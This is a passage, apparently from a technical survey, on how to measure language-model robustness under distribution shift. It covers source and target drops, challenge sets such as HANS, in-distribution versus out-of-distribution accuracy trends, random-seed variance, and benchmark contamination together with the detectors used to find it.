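$$R^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(IDD)}{\text{Var}(IDD) + \text{Var}(TD)}$$

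This is above zero whenever domains differ in difficulty at all. Under the same assumption, an $R^2$ of 0.27 would mean that the variance of the in-domain difference is only about a third of the variance of the target drop (0.27/0.73 = 0.37). A high $R^2$ is therefore a reason not to read too much into the source drop of a single shift, and it isn't evidence that models transfer well.

### Do challenge sets overstate the problem?

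Calderon and colleagues criticise robustness research for concentrating on challenge sets and measuring only the source drop. These sets are difficult by design, so the in-domain difference is probably large, in which case the source drop exaggerates how badly models transfer. The same concern applies to BOSS, for which Yuan and colleagues deliberately favoured datasets with large drops.

The argument is reasonable, but Calderon and colleagues' benchmark contains no challenge sets, only natural changes of topic. Whether a given challenge set has a large in-domain difference is a separate empirical question, and for HANS the answer seems to be no. BERT scored 84% on MNLI and, averaged over all the parts of HANS, about 55%. That is a source drop of about 29 points. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored nearly 100% on HANS. Taking that as $TT$ gives:

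$$TD \approx 100 - 55 = 45 \qquad IDD \approx 84 - 100 = -16$$

So HANS is an easy test for a model that has seen similar examples, and the source drop understates how badly BERT transferred to it. These figures are rough because HANS has two labels where MNLI has three, and because the retrained model may have learned the templates instead of the grammar, as its failures on unfamiliar templates suggest. But McCoy and colleagues had independent reasons to blame the training data more than the model. In other work, the same version of BERT did well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object, yet it got 0% on HANS pairs that swap the two.

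Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, devised a test for challenge sets that are too small to train a model from scratch. They took a model trained on the original dataset, fine-tuned it on a few challenge examples, and tested it again on both datasets. If the gap between the two scores closes and the original score holds, the original training data probably lacked the kind of example found in the challenge set. If neither score changes, the weakness is more likely in the model.

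The experiments covered five NLI challenge sets and one for question answering. The NLI models were ESIM and the simpler decomposable attention model, and the question-answering models were BiDAF and QANet. All four are older designs without BERT-style pretraining.

| Challenge set | How it alters the original examples | Gap after further training | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Over 90% closed by 100 examples (ESIM) | Stays high |
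| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Over 90% closed by 100 examples (ESIM) | Stays high |
| Spelling errors | Misspells words | Mostly remains | Unchanged |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | Mostly remains | Unchanged |
| Numerical reasoning | Uses pairs that involve quantities | Closed by 100 examples (ESIM) | Falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Adds a misleading sentence to the passage | Over 60% closed by 400 examples (BiDAF) | Falls |

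For word overlap and negation, most of the source drop was a failure to transfer that very little data could repair. One hundred examples is less than 0.03% of MNLI's training set. The spelling errors fit Calderon and colleagues' suspicion better, since they stayed hard even after the models had seen some, although a few hundred examples may not be enough to learn from. (Length mismatch was hardly a challenge for ESIM in the first place, with a gap of only 2.5 points.)

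A closed gap can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn numerical reasoning from as few as 50 examples, and they found a simpler explanation in the numerical set. About 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are labeled "neutral". Three simple rules scored over 80%. The models had probably replaced one shortcut with another, which would also explain why their scores on MNLI fell.

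Not all challenge sets, therefore, overstate the failure to transfer. Calderon and colleagues can say with more confidence that a drop on a challenge set doesn't predict the drop on ordinary text from a new source. That claim is about how common examples like those in challenge sets are in ordinary text.

### What the target drop needs and what it mixes together

The main practical obstacle to scoring the drop against the target is a shortage of labelled target data for training. A fair comparison needs as much of it as there is source data, but most OOD test sets come with far less or none. Koh and colleagues preferred this comparison in principle but couldn't use it for any of the ten official WILDS datasets, because the training domains contain most of the available examples.

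Where they could, they replaced part of the source training data with target data, keeping the total about the same, and tested the resulting model on the target. This needs fewer target labels than training only on target data. But the model has to fit both domains, so it may score lower than a model trained only on the target, which would make the target drop look too small. Human scores, like those for GLUE-X, are another partial substitute, though a test that is harder for people isn't necessarily harder for a model.

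Even with enough labels, $TT$ depends on the quality of the target's training data as well as the difficulty of its test. If domain C has few training examples, or carelessly labelled ones, a model trained on C will do badly and C will look like a hard domain. Koh and colleagues had this problem with the Amazon categories, where some category-specific models had far fewer reviews to learn from than the four-category model. Finding no target drop in the other categories therefore doesn't prove that the four-category model lost no performance there.

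Differences in labelling rules can produce a target drop, the gap on target data between a model trained in the target domain and one transferred from the source. If annotators in the target domain use a stricter definition of "toxic", the model trained there learns that definition and the transferred model doesn't. The transferred model then scores lower, although its language understanding may be just as good.

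*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates some of these causes. It divides the change in a model's loss, a measure of error, into three parts:

- harder examples of kinds that were common in training
- a changed relationship between inputs and labels
- poor performance on kinds of example that were rare or absent in training.

The second part, which Calderon and colleagues' target drop combines with the third, would capture a stricter definition of "toxic". The experiments, though, used data tables and images rather than text. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) offers another way to divide a drop. It suggests first reducing a text to a short list of numbers or recognizable concepts, and leaves direct analysis of text to future work.

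The way a test set is built can also make it harder unintentionally. In image recognition, models scored 11.7 points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on the original ImageNet test set, although ImageNet-v2 was a replication meant to match the original's quality. Engstrom et al. (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to statistical bias in the matching and estimated that 3.6 points remained unexplained.

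Studies still report source drops and give them a stronger interpretation than they can bear. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) takes a model trained on OLID, an English dataset, and tests it on English, French and Arabic examples from another dataset, MLMA. The drop on English MLMA counts as the effect of changing datasets. Any further drop on French or Arabic counts as the true cost of changing languages. For a language $L$, Calderon and colleagues' terms show what that further drop contains:

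$$SD(L) - SD(\text{en}) = [TD(L) - TD(\text{en})] + [TT(\text{en}) - TT(L)]$$

The first bracket is the extra failure to transfer. The second is the difference in difficulty between the English and the French or Arabic parts of MLMA, which is unrelated to transfer. Training a model on each part of MLMA would give the missing $TT$ scores.

The source drop still matters to someone who uses a model. A customer who buys a classifier because it scored 90% on A, and then runs it on C, gets 15 more wrong answers per hundred than they would expect from that score, even though the target drop is −5. The target drop helps the customer decide whether to label data and train a new model, which would gain 5 points on B but lose 5 on C.

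Koh and colleagues found a case like C outside language, in records of pedestrians stopped by New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Models that predicted whether a person had one were much less accurate for some racial groups and locations than for others. Training models specifically on the groups or locations with the worst results didn't reduce the disparities, so they concluded that distribution shift wasn't the cause. They suspected noisier data, possibly because of biased policing. Making the models more robust to distribution shift would have been the wrong remedy, but the extra errors would still have affected the people in those groups.

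## Whether in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy

Source and target drops describe one model on one shift. Researchers can also test many models on the same shift to see whether those with higher ID scores have higher OOD scores. If they reliably do, a developer without OOD data can choose a model by ID accuracy alone. The best evidence for this pattern comes from image classification, and the evidence for language is patchier.

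### The linear trend

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. On many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The table gives the line's $R^2$ on five shifts.

| Training data | Test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
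| CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object) | CIFAR-10.2, a later replication | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (photos of 1,000 kinds of object) | ImageNet-V2, a later replication | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| Photos from wildlife cameras | Photos from other cameras | 0.881 (pretrained models), 0.536 (others) |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise added | 0.44 |

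On a plot of out-of-distribution (OOD) against in-distribution (ID) accuracy, the line that models follow usually runs below the diagonal, so they lose accuracy, but by a predictable amount. A different architecture, longer training or more ID data moved a model along this line rather than off it. Pretraining on other images changed the line on some shifts, such as the wildlife cameras, but not on others. On one shift, to tissue slides from a new hospital, there was no line. Models that scored 95% on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new ones.

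The fits use accuracies rescaled by the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simplified theory of why a line might appear. Suppose the examples of two classes form two round clouds in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$, multiplies their width by $\gamma$, and pushes their centres in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to a right angle with the one direction that a linear classifier uses, so the push hardly matters. What remains is

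$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID accuracy})$$

The predicted relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The argument fails if the direction of the shift depends on the models. Someone who knows the models can choose a direction that hurts some of them more than others, and pretraining data that contain information about the shift can lift a model above the line. Both exceptions matter for language benchmarks, because all the models are pretrained and many test sets, such as ANLI, were built from examples that models got wrong.

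### Effective robustness

If OOD accuracy normally rises with ID accuracy, a high OOD score may show only that a model is good at the task in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore proposed measuring a model's height above the line:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \text{OOD accuracy}(f) - \beta(\text{ID accuracy}(f))$$

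Here $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that the fitted line predicts for an ordinary model with ID accuracy $x$. In their example, one model scores 80% ID and 75% OOD, and another scores 90% ID and 76% OOD. Suppose that ordinary models follow the formula above with a slope of 0.7.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 72.2% | +2.8 |
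| B | 90% | 76% | 81.5% | −5.5 |

Model B gets more OOD examples right, but fewer than its ID accuracy predicts. B is still the better choice of the two for the OOD data. Taori and colleagues recognized this problem and added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy when a method is applied to a given model. A useful method should improve both measures.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used methods meant to improve robustness. On new, unaltered photos, these methods gave little or no effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts. Training on much more data sometimes helped, but only slightly. The best such model reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

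### The language evidence from GLUE-X

For language, new SQuAD test sets had already shown a nearly linear relationship between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores in 2020, but they covered only question answering and kept the annotation process unchanged. GLUE-X covers more tasks, and Yang and colleagues report that ID and OOD scores are linearly related in most cases, though much more clearly for some tasks than for others.

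Their main text names MRPC, the news paraphrase task, as an exception where the two scores are inversely correlated. The rest of the paper doesn't bear this out. An appendix calls the relation on MRPC and QQP "extremely weak", and the published scores of the 19 fine-tuned models give positive correlations for both:

| Task | Range of ID scores | Range of OOD scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
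| MRPC | 84.5 to 92.6 | 57.8 to 72.7 | 0.60 |
| QQP | 88.6 to 90.6 | 64.8 to 77.2 | 0.71 |
| STS-B | 82.3 to 88.1 | 66.2 to 81.1 | 0.95 |

The claim that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are inversely related may be left over from the earlier version of GLUE-X, which tested paraphrase models partly on entailment datasets. The published results include no language task on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

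Some MRPC scores are far from a straight line fitted to them. The line predicts 63.2 for T5-small, which scored 71.6, and 65.9 for ELECTRA-base, which scored 59.5. All three sizes of T5 scored at least 4.8 points above the line. Something about T5 seems to help here, possibly its pretraining data, but these scores don't identify the cause.

Chance also weakens the relation on MRPC. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of fine-tuning BERT Base on MRPC. The runs in the top 15% on the validation set scored on average only 0.09 points higher on the test set than the other runs, even though both sets come from the same source. GLUE-X's ID scores are validation scores, so small differences between them on MRPC mean very little.

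### Four patterns in BOSS

Yuan and colleagues looked for trends by producing versions of T5 and DeBERTa with low, medium and high ID scores, rather than by comparing many published models. They varied the model's size and the number of training steps, training examples and trainable weights. They describe three common patterns and one exception, and suggest how shortcuts could produce the second and third patterns and the exception.

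| Pattern as ID score rises | Where it appears | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OOD score rises in a straight line | Sentiment, entity recognition, and Civil Comments to Implicit Hate and ToxiGen | What the model learns about the task carries over |
| OOD score rises slowly, then quickly | SQuAD to AdvQA, NewsQA and SearchQA | The model learns shortcuts first and the task later |
| OOD score falls, then rises (a V) | MNLI to ANLI, ContractNLI and WANLI | Middling models learn a distracting task, such as spotting word overlap, which better models ignore |
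| OOD score falls | Civil Comments to AdvCivil | The model relies more and more on shortcuts, which the attack program's edits remove |

These explanations are plausible, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test them. Testing them would require measuring how much each version of a model relies on a shortcut, for example by scoring it on HANS, and checking whether this reliance peaks at the turning point. Yuan and colleagues also removed outlying points by hand before fitting the lines, so the patterns look cleaner than they are in the full data. Each pattern also has at least one simpler explanation to rule out.

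**Slow, then quick.** BOSS plots ordinary scores, not rescaled ones, and a straight line on the probit scale looks bent on an ordinary scale. Take a line with slope 1 on the probit scale that passes through T5-large's actual scores, 93% on SQuAD and 51% on AdvQA. It predicts these scores for weaker versions:

| SQuAD | AdvQA |
|---|---|
| 40 | 4 |
| 60 | 11 |
| 80 | 27 |
| 93 | 51 |

Raising a model's SQuAD score from 40 to 60 adds 7 points on AdvQA, while raising it from 80 to 93 adds 24. AdvQA scores thus rise faster at higher SQuAD scores, even though what the model is learning doesn't change. The same effect may explain why the sentiment results, which are classified as linear, form two lines, a flatter one for T5-small and a steeper one for the larger, more accurate models.

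The way people collected AdvQA could also cause a bend, because they wrote its questions to fool particular models. Taori and colleagues found a bend in ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen because the network ResNet-50 got them wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the sharpest bend is on SearchQA, whose questions weren't written to fool models.

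Rescaling can't explain the V-shaped pattern, since it never turns a fall into a rise. But the ANLI scores all lie between about 28% and 38%, so the V only covers models that are slightly worse or slightly better than guessing, which would score about 33%. The low point is probably not just noise, because pure guessing on 3,200 test examples would rarely score more than two points away from 33%. A model that shares the weaknesses ANLI's writers exploited would be expected to score below chance, which gives the shortcut explanation some support. That explanation has less support on ContractNLI, where a model's score can depend mainly on which answer it favours.

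**The fall.** The AdvCivil result may have more to do with the balance of labels than with shortcuts. Two prompted models in the same preprint give a clue. T0-3B scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B, with examples in its prompt, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. These look like the scores of one model that calls almost everything toxic and another that calls almost everything benign. If so, roughly 10% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil is toxic. For a model that correctly labels a share $t$ of toxic comments and a share $b$ of benign ones,

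$$\text{Civil Comments} \approx 0.1t + 0.9b \qquad \text{AdvCivil} \approx 0.8t + 0.2b$$

A model that always answers "toxic" ($t=1$, $b=0$) scores 10% ID and 80% OOD. One with $t=0.5$ and $b=0.9$ scores 86% and 58%, close to T5-large's 87.2% and 57.5%. As a model becomes more likely to answer "benign", its ID score rises and its OOD score falls, whether or not it uses shortcuts. Separate scores for toxic and benign comments would show how much of the OOD drop this tendency explains.

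### Same ID score, different OOD scores

A trend across models with in-distribution scores from 30% to 90% doesn't help much in choosing between two models that both score 84%. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) studied this case by fine-tuning BERT Base on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples.

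| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, word-overlap pairs where "entailment" is wrong | 5% | 55% |
| HANS, only those that swap subject and object | 0% | 66% |

The subject-object pairs are the easiest of these for people. One asks whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" entails "the lawyer visited the doctor".

On MNLI, the 100 runs had similar average accuracy and made similar predictions on individual examples. Any two runs agreed on 93.1% of the examples, and on 72% of the examples all 100 were right or all 100 were wrong. On HANS, scores varied little between runs in five of the six main categories but widely in the sixth, which contains the word-overlap pairs where "entailment" is wrong.

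The 100 models have practically the same ID accuracy, so nearly all of their spread on HANS is a difference in effective robustness, as defined above, caused only by the random seed. A researcher who trains one model with a new method and one without could find a difference of 30 percentage points on the word-overlap pairs even if the method has no effect. The 16% in the original HANS study is best treated as one result from a wide range of possible results.

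McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that nothing in BERT's design favours those that use grammar. Later work supports the idea of distinct solutions. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and others found that runs that did well on word overlap and runs that did badly lie in separate basins, so moving gradually from the weights of a model in one group to those of a model in the other passes through models with higher error.

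The pretraining seed also matters. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) uses ten versions each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Versions of the same size differed only in their pretraining seed. The researchers fine-tuned them on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts the models had learned separately. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across versions of the smaller model and from 30% to 54% across versions of the larger one. Repeating only the fine-tuning, as in the BERT experiment, would miss this variation.

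### Whether one OOD score predicts another

Even if ID accuracy can't separate two models, a good score on one OOD test might make a good score on another more likely. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this for NLI. Two OOD scores can rise together simply because both rise with ID accuracy, so the researchers removed the effect of ID accuracy before comparing the scores.

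The researchers used two families of open models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion). They fine-tuned each model on 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI, in three separate runs, and also tried 64 and 32 examples. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The models answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the premise entails the hypothesis, without a new classification layer. The researchers dropped all pairs labelled "neutral" so that every dataset had two labels, which makes chance accuracy 50%.

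At many checkpoints $t$ during training, they measured the ID score $s_t^{\text{ind}}$ and the score on each of seven OOD datasets $d$. For each dataset they fitted a smooth curve $f^d$ that predicts the OOD score from the ID score, and kept what was left over:

$$e_t^d = s_t^{\text{ood}:d} - f^d(s_t^{\text{ind}})$$

This residual is a form of effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from the same model at other points in training instead of from other models. The partial correlation between two OOD datasets is then the ordinary correlation between their residuals:

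$$\rho^{d_1,d_2} = \text{corr}(\mathbf{e}^{d_1}, \mathbf{e}^{d_2})$$

Four invented checkpoints show why the adjustment matters. Here a straight line is enough for the prediction.

| ID score | Score on test 1 | Predicted | Residual | Score on test 2 | Predicted | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 | 50 | +2 | 44 | 45 | −1 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| 80 | 68 | 70 | −2 | 56 | 55 | +1 |
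| 90 | 82 | 80 | +2 | 59 | 60 | −1 |

The raw scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.94, but the partial correlation is −1. Whenever this model does better on test 1 than its in-distribution score predicts, it does worse than predicted on test 2.

Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern in the real data. Partial correlations were strongly positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and the same pair could be positive for one model and negative for another. The correlations didn't become consistently stronger in larger models, nor did they differ much between training on MNLI and SNLI. Whether two tests measure the same thing therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the tests.

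The final scores show the same thing more simply. They are averages over three runs for the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples.

| Test set | OPT-30B | OLMo2-32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

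The models score within two points of each other on SNLI, MNLI and RTE. Testing them only on SciTail would suggest that OPT is far more robust, while testing them only on PAWS would suggest the opposite. OPT's accuracy is near chance on PAWS, which could not be predicted from its 86.0% on MNLI.

The partial correlations may be unreliable. OPT's accuracy is close to 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, so its residuals there are probably mostly noise, and correlations between noisy residuals can easily change sign. Training on 128 examples is also unstable. After training on MNLI, OLMo2-32B averaged 87.4% on it, with a standard deviation of 12 points across the three runs, and OLMo2-13B reached only 61.2%. PAWS also has the problem of mismatched labels because it is a paraphrase dataset. The researchers couldn't establish whether the models had seen any of the test sets in pretraining. The disagreement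 between SciTail and PAWS, at 16 and 20 points in opposite directions, is harder to dismiss than the sign of any one correlation.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares checkpoints from pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Some checkpoints fall back on memorized patterns where others do the task as presented, and the paper tests whether a checkpoint that falls back on them on SST-2 also does so on IMDb. The average correlation between datasets was usually low, which agrees with Boglioni and colleagues, but it was higher in larger models, contrary to their findings.

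*Evaluating Multi-Dimensional Generalization of Large Language Models in Temporal Extraction Tasks* (2026) reports more agreement between tests. The researchers tested how well models find expressions of time, such as dates, in a text. Model rankings were moderately to strongly correlated for most pairs of test sets, but rankings on adversarially altered text didn't match those on new combinations of familiar elements. These correlations use raw rankings, and the study also finds that a model's score on the basic task generally predicts its other scores well. The agreement may therefore come largely from some models being better overall, an effect that a partial correlation would remove.

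### What one OOD score justifies

How well a score on one OOD test predicts a score on another depends on which models are being compared. If one model is much better than another on the ID test and on one OOD test, it will probably also do better on most other tests of ordinary text. GLUE-X's results across 19 models support this, as do the image studies. However, only the order of the models can be predicted this way, not their scores, because each shift has its own line relating ID to OOD accuracy, and fitting that line requires testing several models on the new data.

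If two models have similar ID scores, a better result on one OOD test is only weak evidence that the model will do better on another. The seed experiments show that the advantage may disappear when the same model is retrained with a different seed. Claiming that a method improves robustness in general, and not just on HANS, requires results from several seeds and several kinds of OOD dataset, with each dataset's score reported separately.

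## Why an instruction-tuned model has no known in-distribution set

Developers of instruction-tuned models rarely publish which labelled examples the models learned a task from. Even when they do, all five steps of the standard procedure are hard to carry out.

### Choosing one dataset and fitting the model to it

Step 1 requires a single labelled dataset to serve as ID, but an instruction-tuned model has learned from many. *The Flan Collection* (2023) merges the most popular earlier public collections of instruction data. Its "held-in" tasks, those covered by the training mixture, include question answering and NLI. Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5 tuned on this kind of data, and its tuning data included training examples for every dataset in their experiment except one. Some newer models have the same overlap. According to *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*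 (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026), the later training of OLMo 2, an open model, included the training split of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

If the mixture contains several NLI datasets, any of them could equally be treated as the source. Suppose a model learned from both MNLI and SNLI and scores 92 on one and 89 on the other. Its drop is 3 points or −3 points, depending on which dataset the researcher calls ID.

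The older benchmarks have a mild version of this problem. GLUE-X and BOSS both fine-tune T5, whose pretraining included multitask training, as Gupta and colleagues note. If those tasks included QQP, one of the test sets for MRPC, T5 had already seen labelled examples from it. That would explain why all three sizes of T5 scored above the trend across models on QQP.

Step 2 fits the model's weights to the ID dataset. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and at most adds a few worked examples, called demonstrations, to the prompt. Some studies then treat the dataset that supplied the demonstrations as ID. Yuan and colleagues did this for BOSS, and also tried demonstrations from the OOD datasets' own training data. These were generally no better than the ID demonstrations and often slightly worse, although they should have helped more if demonstrations worked like training data. Question answering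 was the exception. On NewsQA, the F1 score of gpt-3.5-turbo rose from 50.4 with SQuAD demonstrations to 56.6 with NewsQA ones, possibly because the model could infer from them what kind of question and answer to expect. A model seems to learn more about the format than about the task from a few demonstrations, so treating their source as ID is a poor substitute for knowing what data the model was trained on.

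### Turning text into a label

A fine-tuned classifier can only output one of its labels, so step 3 is straightforward. A prompted model writes text, so researchers have to decide how to read a label from it. They can search the text for an answer or compare the probabilities the model gives to each permitted answer word. Either way, the score partly measures how well the model handles the format.

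An extreme case is T0-3B, an instruction-tuned model that scored 0 on all four entity recognition datasets in BOSS. It scored 80.8 on SQuAD, so the zeros probably come from a failure to produce the required format. Its drop from the ID dataset to each OOD dataset is also 0, so it would count as perfectly robust if robustness were measured by that drop.

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral base models, which had no instruction tuning, on five NLI datasets. They posed the items as multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the answer letters. Without demonstrations, the models did poorly on four of the five datasets. A single demonstration raised accuracy sharply, and the gains levelled off at around ten demonstrations. One example can't have taught the models much about entailment, so the scores without demonstrations must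 have understated what they could do. It is unclear which score should count as the in-distribution score.

Models also favour particular answers regardless of the question. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* corrects for this by subtracting from each answer's score $s_y$ its average over all $n$ test items, then choosing the highest:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_y \left[\, s_y(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_y(x_i) \right]$$

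The correction makes a large difference when the input is unusual. On MNLI with all nouns deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items, compared with 52% on the original text. It kept 22% of its above-chance performance when measured by raw accuracy and 49% with the correction, so about a third of the apparent loss came from a stronger preference for one label. A natural shift could have the same effect, and a researcher who reports only raw accuracy would mistake it for a failure to understand the new text.

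The correction isn't always possible, because some companies don't release their models' answer probabilities. It also pushes a model towards using every label, which would be a mistake on a dataset like Civil Comments, where most comments are benign. The study used only one prompt wording per task, and other wordings could give different scores. Companies can also change a hosted model without notice, so a second run may not test the same model.

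### Test sets that are already on the web

Step 4 needs data from a source that the model wasn't trained on. Most familiar test sets are public and old. IMDb dates from 2011, SNLI from 2015 and SQuAD from 2016, so a model pretrained on a large web crawl may have been trained on them. When training data contains test examples or close copies of them, researchers call it contamination. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes leaks of the input text alone from leaks that include the correct answer. A model trained on a review without its label still has to predict whether the review is positive.

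Two groups have measured the overlap by searching training text directly.

| Test data | Text searched | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD passages | The Pile, a 2020 corpus | 2.8% |
| SQuAD passages | DCLM-baseline, a corpus of web text up to 2022 | 40.1% |
| SQuAD passages | Two web crawls from early 2025 | 2.7% and 33.0% |
| CoQA passages (questions asked in conversation) | DCLM-baseline | 18.4% |
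| MNLI premises | OLMo 2's pretraining data | 21% |
| ANLI premises, rounds 1 and 2 | OLMo 2's pretraining data | 72% and 71% |
| Long hypotheses in MNLI and ANLI | OLMo 2's pretraining data | 1–4% |

The SQuAD and CoQA figures come from *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which split each passage into overlapping stretches of 50 characters and counted it as found if at least 80% of them occurred somewhere in the corpus. The NLI figures come from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, which looked for shorter matches, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

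The 40.1% for SQuAD is less serious than it sounds because Xu and colleagues searched for the passages and not the questions. The passages come from Wikipedia, which many websites copy, so a match doesn't mean that the corpus contains SQuAD itself. The NLI results fit this reading. Most ANLI premises also come from Wikipedia and turn up often, while the hypotheses, which people wrote for the dataset, hardly ever do. But exact search misses reworded copies, so some questions or hypotheses may still have leaked. The two crawls from 2025 also differ by a factor of twelve, so no single percentage can serve as an estimate for a model whose training text is secret.

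There is less evidence on sentiment. None of the 24 benchmarks Xu and colleagues checked is a sentiment dataset. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tested SST-2 indirectly, by hiding a word in each sentence and asking Qwen3.8-27B to restore it, and SST-2 didn't stand out from the other datasets. IMDb may be more exposed, because its labels come from star ratings that reviewers post with their text. A crawl of the website could collect both even if it didn't include the dataset.

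Overlap only matters for a benchmark if it changes the scores. To find out, Madaan and colleagues pretrained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on text they could search. They then subtracted each model's accuracy on the test examples without overlap from its accuracy on all of them:

$$\text{estimated gain} = \text{accuracy on all examples} - \text{accuracy on clean examples}$$

Large parts of MNLI and SNLI overlapped with the training text, but the estimated gain from this overlap was close to zero. For ANLI, the estimated gain rose sharply at the strictest setting, but the rise is probably noise because almost every ANLI example overlapped somewhere, leaving few clean examples. HANS hardly overlapped at all, as expected, since its sentences are generated from templates. The smaller model's result is weak evidence because the model never scored above chance on MNLI, SNLI or HANS.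 Neither model had any instruction tuning, which is the stage at which developers deliberately add labelled examples.

Models can score highly on NLI without having memorised the test items. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* includes 316 new NLI pairs built on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, half of them in MNLI's style and half without its best-known shortcuts. Eight large models, none of which can have seen the pairs, scored between 93% and 100% on them. The pairs are easier than MNLI, so these results don't rule out memorisation in the models' MNLI scores.

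### Whether a detector can settle the question

When the training text is secret, researchers can only look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour. Zarzecki and colleagues tested three detectors on 25 models in cases where it was known whether the model was contaminated. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%.

One of them, LLM Dataset Inference, compares a suspect dataset with a reference dataset that the model was certainly not trained on. If the suspect text is significantly more predictable to the model, the detector reports that the model trained on it. This worked well when the two datasets were closely matched. But on OLMo 2, it reported training on two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, at all three model sizes, though OLMo 2 had trained on neither. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the training and test splits of these benchmarks differ in style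 or difficulty. If so, the detector reported a distribution shift as contamination, and someone designing an OOD test needs to tell the two apart.

Another detector, CoDeC, measures how the model's confidence in an example changes when a second example from the same dataset precedes it. The extra example usually helps with unfamiliar data and helps less if the model was trained on the dataset. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025), which introduced CoDeC, reports that it ranks seen datasets above unseen ones almost perfectly (an AUC of 99.9%). Zarzecki and colleagues also found higher scores for pretraining corpora than for benchmarks used only in evaluation. But training and test splits of the same corpus got almost the same score, so CoDeC couldn't show which split the model was trained on. This is a serious fault in a check for leaked test items. It matters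 less for OOD testing, which only needs to establish whether the model was trained on data from the source at all, but the scores of individual datasets varied too much to settle that either.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, the remaining detector, generates its own reference text. With 2,000 documents per dataset, a realistic size for a benchmark, it was right in only 12 of 32 cases. It was right in 23 of the 32 when its text generator was trained on nearly the full corpora.

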